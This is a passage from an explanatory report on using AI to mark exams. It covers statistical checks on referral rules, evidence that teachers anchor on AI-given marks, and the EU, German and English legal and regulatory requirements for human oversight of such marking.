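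R² can also make referral look better than it is. It doesn't change when one marker's totals are all higher by the same amount, and GPT-6 Astra's totals were nearly two points higher than the assistants' on an exam worth 69.5. After referral, each student's total covers only the accepted work, so students with more accepted work tend to get higher totals from both markers, which raises the correlation by itself. Kortemeyer gives an extreme case in which the AI gives full credit for every accepted item and the assistants give credit for exactly half of them in every script. R² would be 1, although the markers disagreed on half the items. The stricter calculus rule also accepted only items to which the AI had given credit, so its .95 may be inflated in the same way. A department should instead count the wrong decisions among the accepted marks, and have people re-mark a random sample of accepted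 scripts each year.

The simplest rule is to refer every script near the pass mark, but it fails if the AI marker compresses its marks into too narrow a range. In Corsi and colleagues' data, a script that deserved 38 would typically get about 54 from the averaged models, so a rule that referred scripts with AI marks from 35 to 45 would miss it. However confident the AI marker seems, Nagl would also refer scripts that contradict themselves, take a route the rubric does not cover, or contain something the AI marker could not apply a criterion to.

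### Whether a person who sees the AI mark still judges independently

Referral and review protect students only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The mark was randomly labelled as coming from AI or from another teacher. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one.

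Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that when a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up an average of 1.4 points from the right answer, although they could have found it by simple counting. *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, published by The Educator, reports that this gap was 22% larger when the mark was labelled as AI-generated. The main problem seems to be that any earlier mark influences the next marker, although the AI label made that influence stronger.

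The experiment used one short exercise in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. Examiners might check more carefully when a degree result is at stake, or less carefully when they have 100 scripts to mark. An essay also has no right answer that can be found by counting, which could make a wrong mark harder to spot.

Examiners can keep their judgement independent by marking each script before they see the AI's mark, and Nagl recommends that they at least form a view first. This saves no marking time, so the AI becomes a second check instead of a first marker. A department that wants to save time by showing examiners the AI's mark can test whether they catch its errors. It could give some examiners wrong AI marks for scripts whose marks it already knows, and count how many they correct. Nagl considers this the test that human oversight has to pass, and found that nobody had yet run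 it on legal exams.

### What the law and regulators require

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A human signature may not be enough to avoid this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself be such a decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. Nagl infers that an examiner who simply adopts an AI mark risks making a solely automated decision. Anchoring on a wrong mark is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one, though how much review is enough remains unsettled.

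The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, declare accuracy measures, and make the systems robust against manipulation. A university that uses such a system must keep its logs, tell candidates about it, and have it overseen by people with the competence and authority to overrule it. A public university must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and candidates can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision. A regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. A system that only prepares a human assessment may fall outside the high-risk class, but Nagl thinks this exception is unlikely to cover a system that proposes a mark.

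German examination law requires examiners to read each script personally and evaluate it independently. If a candidate raises a substantiated objection, the same examiners must reconsider the mark themselves. An AI marker can propose marks or point out problems, and Kortemeyer's referral rules could direct an examiner's attention, but neither could reduce the number of scripts the examiner must read. Consent under the GDPR would not change this, because the examiner's duty comes from a separate body of law.

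In England, Ofqual's rules cover GCSEs, A levels and many vocational qualifications, but not university degrees. Williamson's paper, published in January 2026, confirms that using AI as the sole marker does not comply with these rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that this is because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person". Williamson adds that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that AI marking is valid, and that current evidence does not support a general case for using it in high-stakes qualifications. Ofqual is more encouraging about using AI to check the quality of human marking. It has not yet decided how much human involvement would be enough if AI marked first.

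The University of Exeter's *Guidance on AI in Marking and Feedback* requires human oversight and says staff should be open with students about when and how they use AI. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* recommend that external examiners see samples of the work and the marks when AI supports marking that counts towards a degree. These samples would help examiners notice a general shift in standards, but they are a weak check for rare mistakes. If an examiner finds no serious error in 20 randomly chosen scripts, as many as 14% of the others could still contain one.
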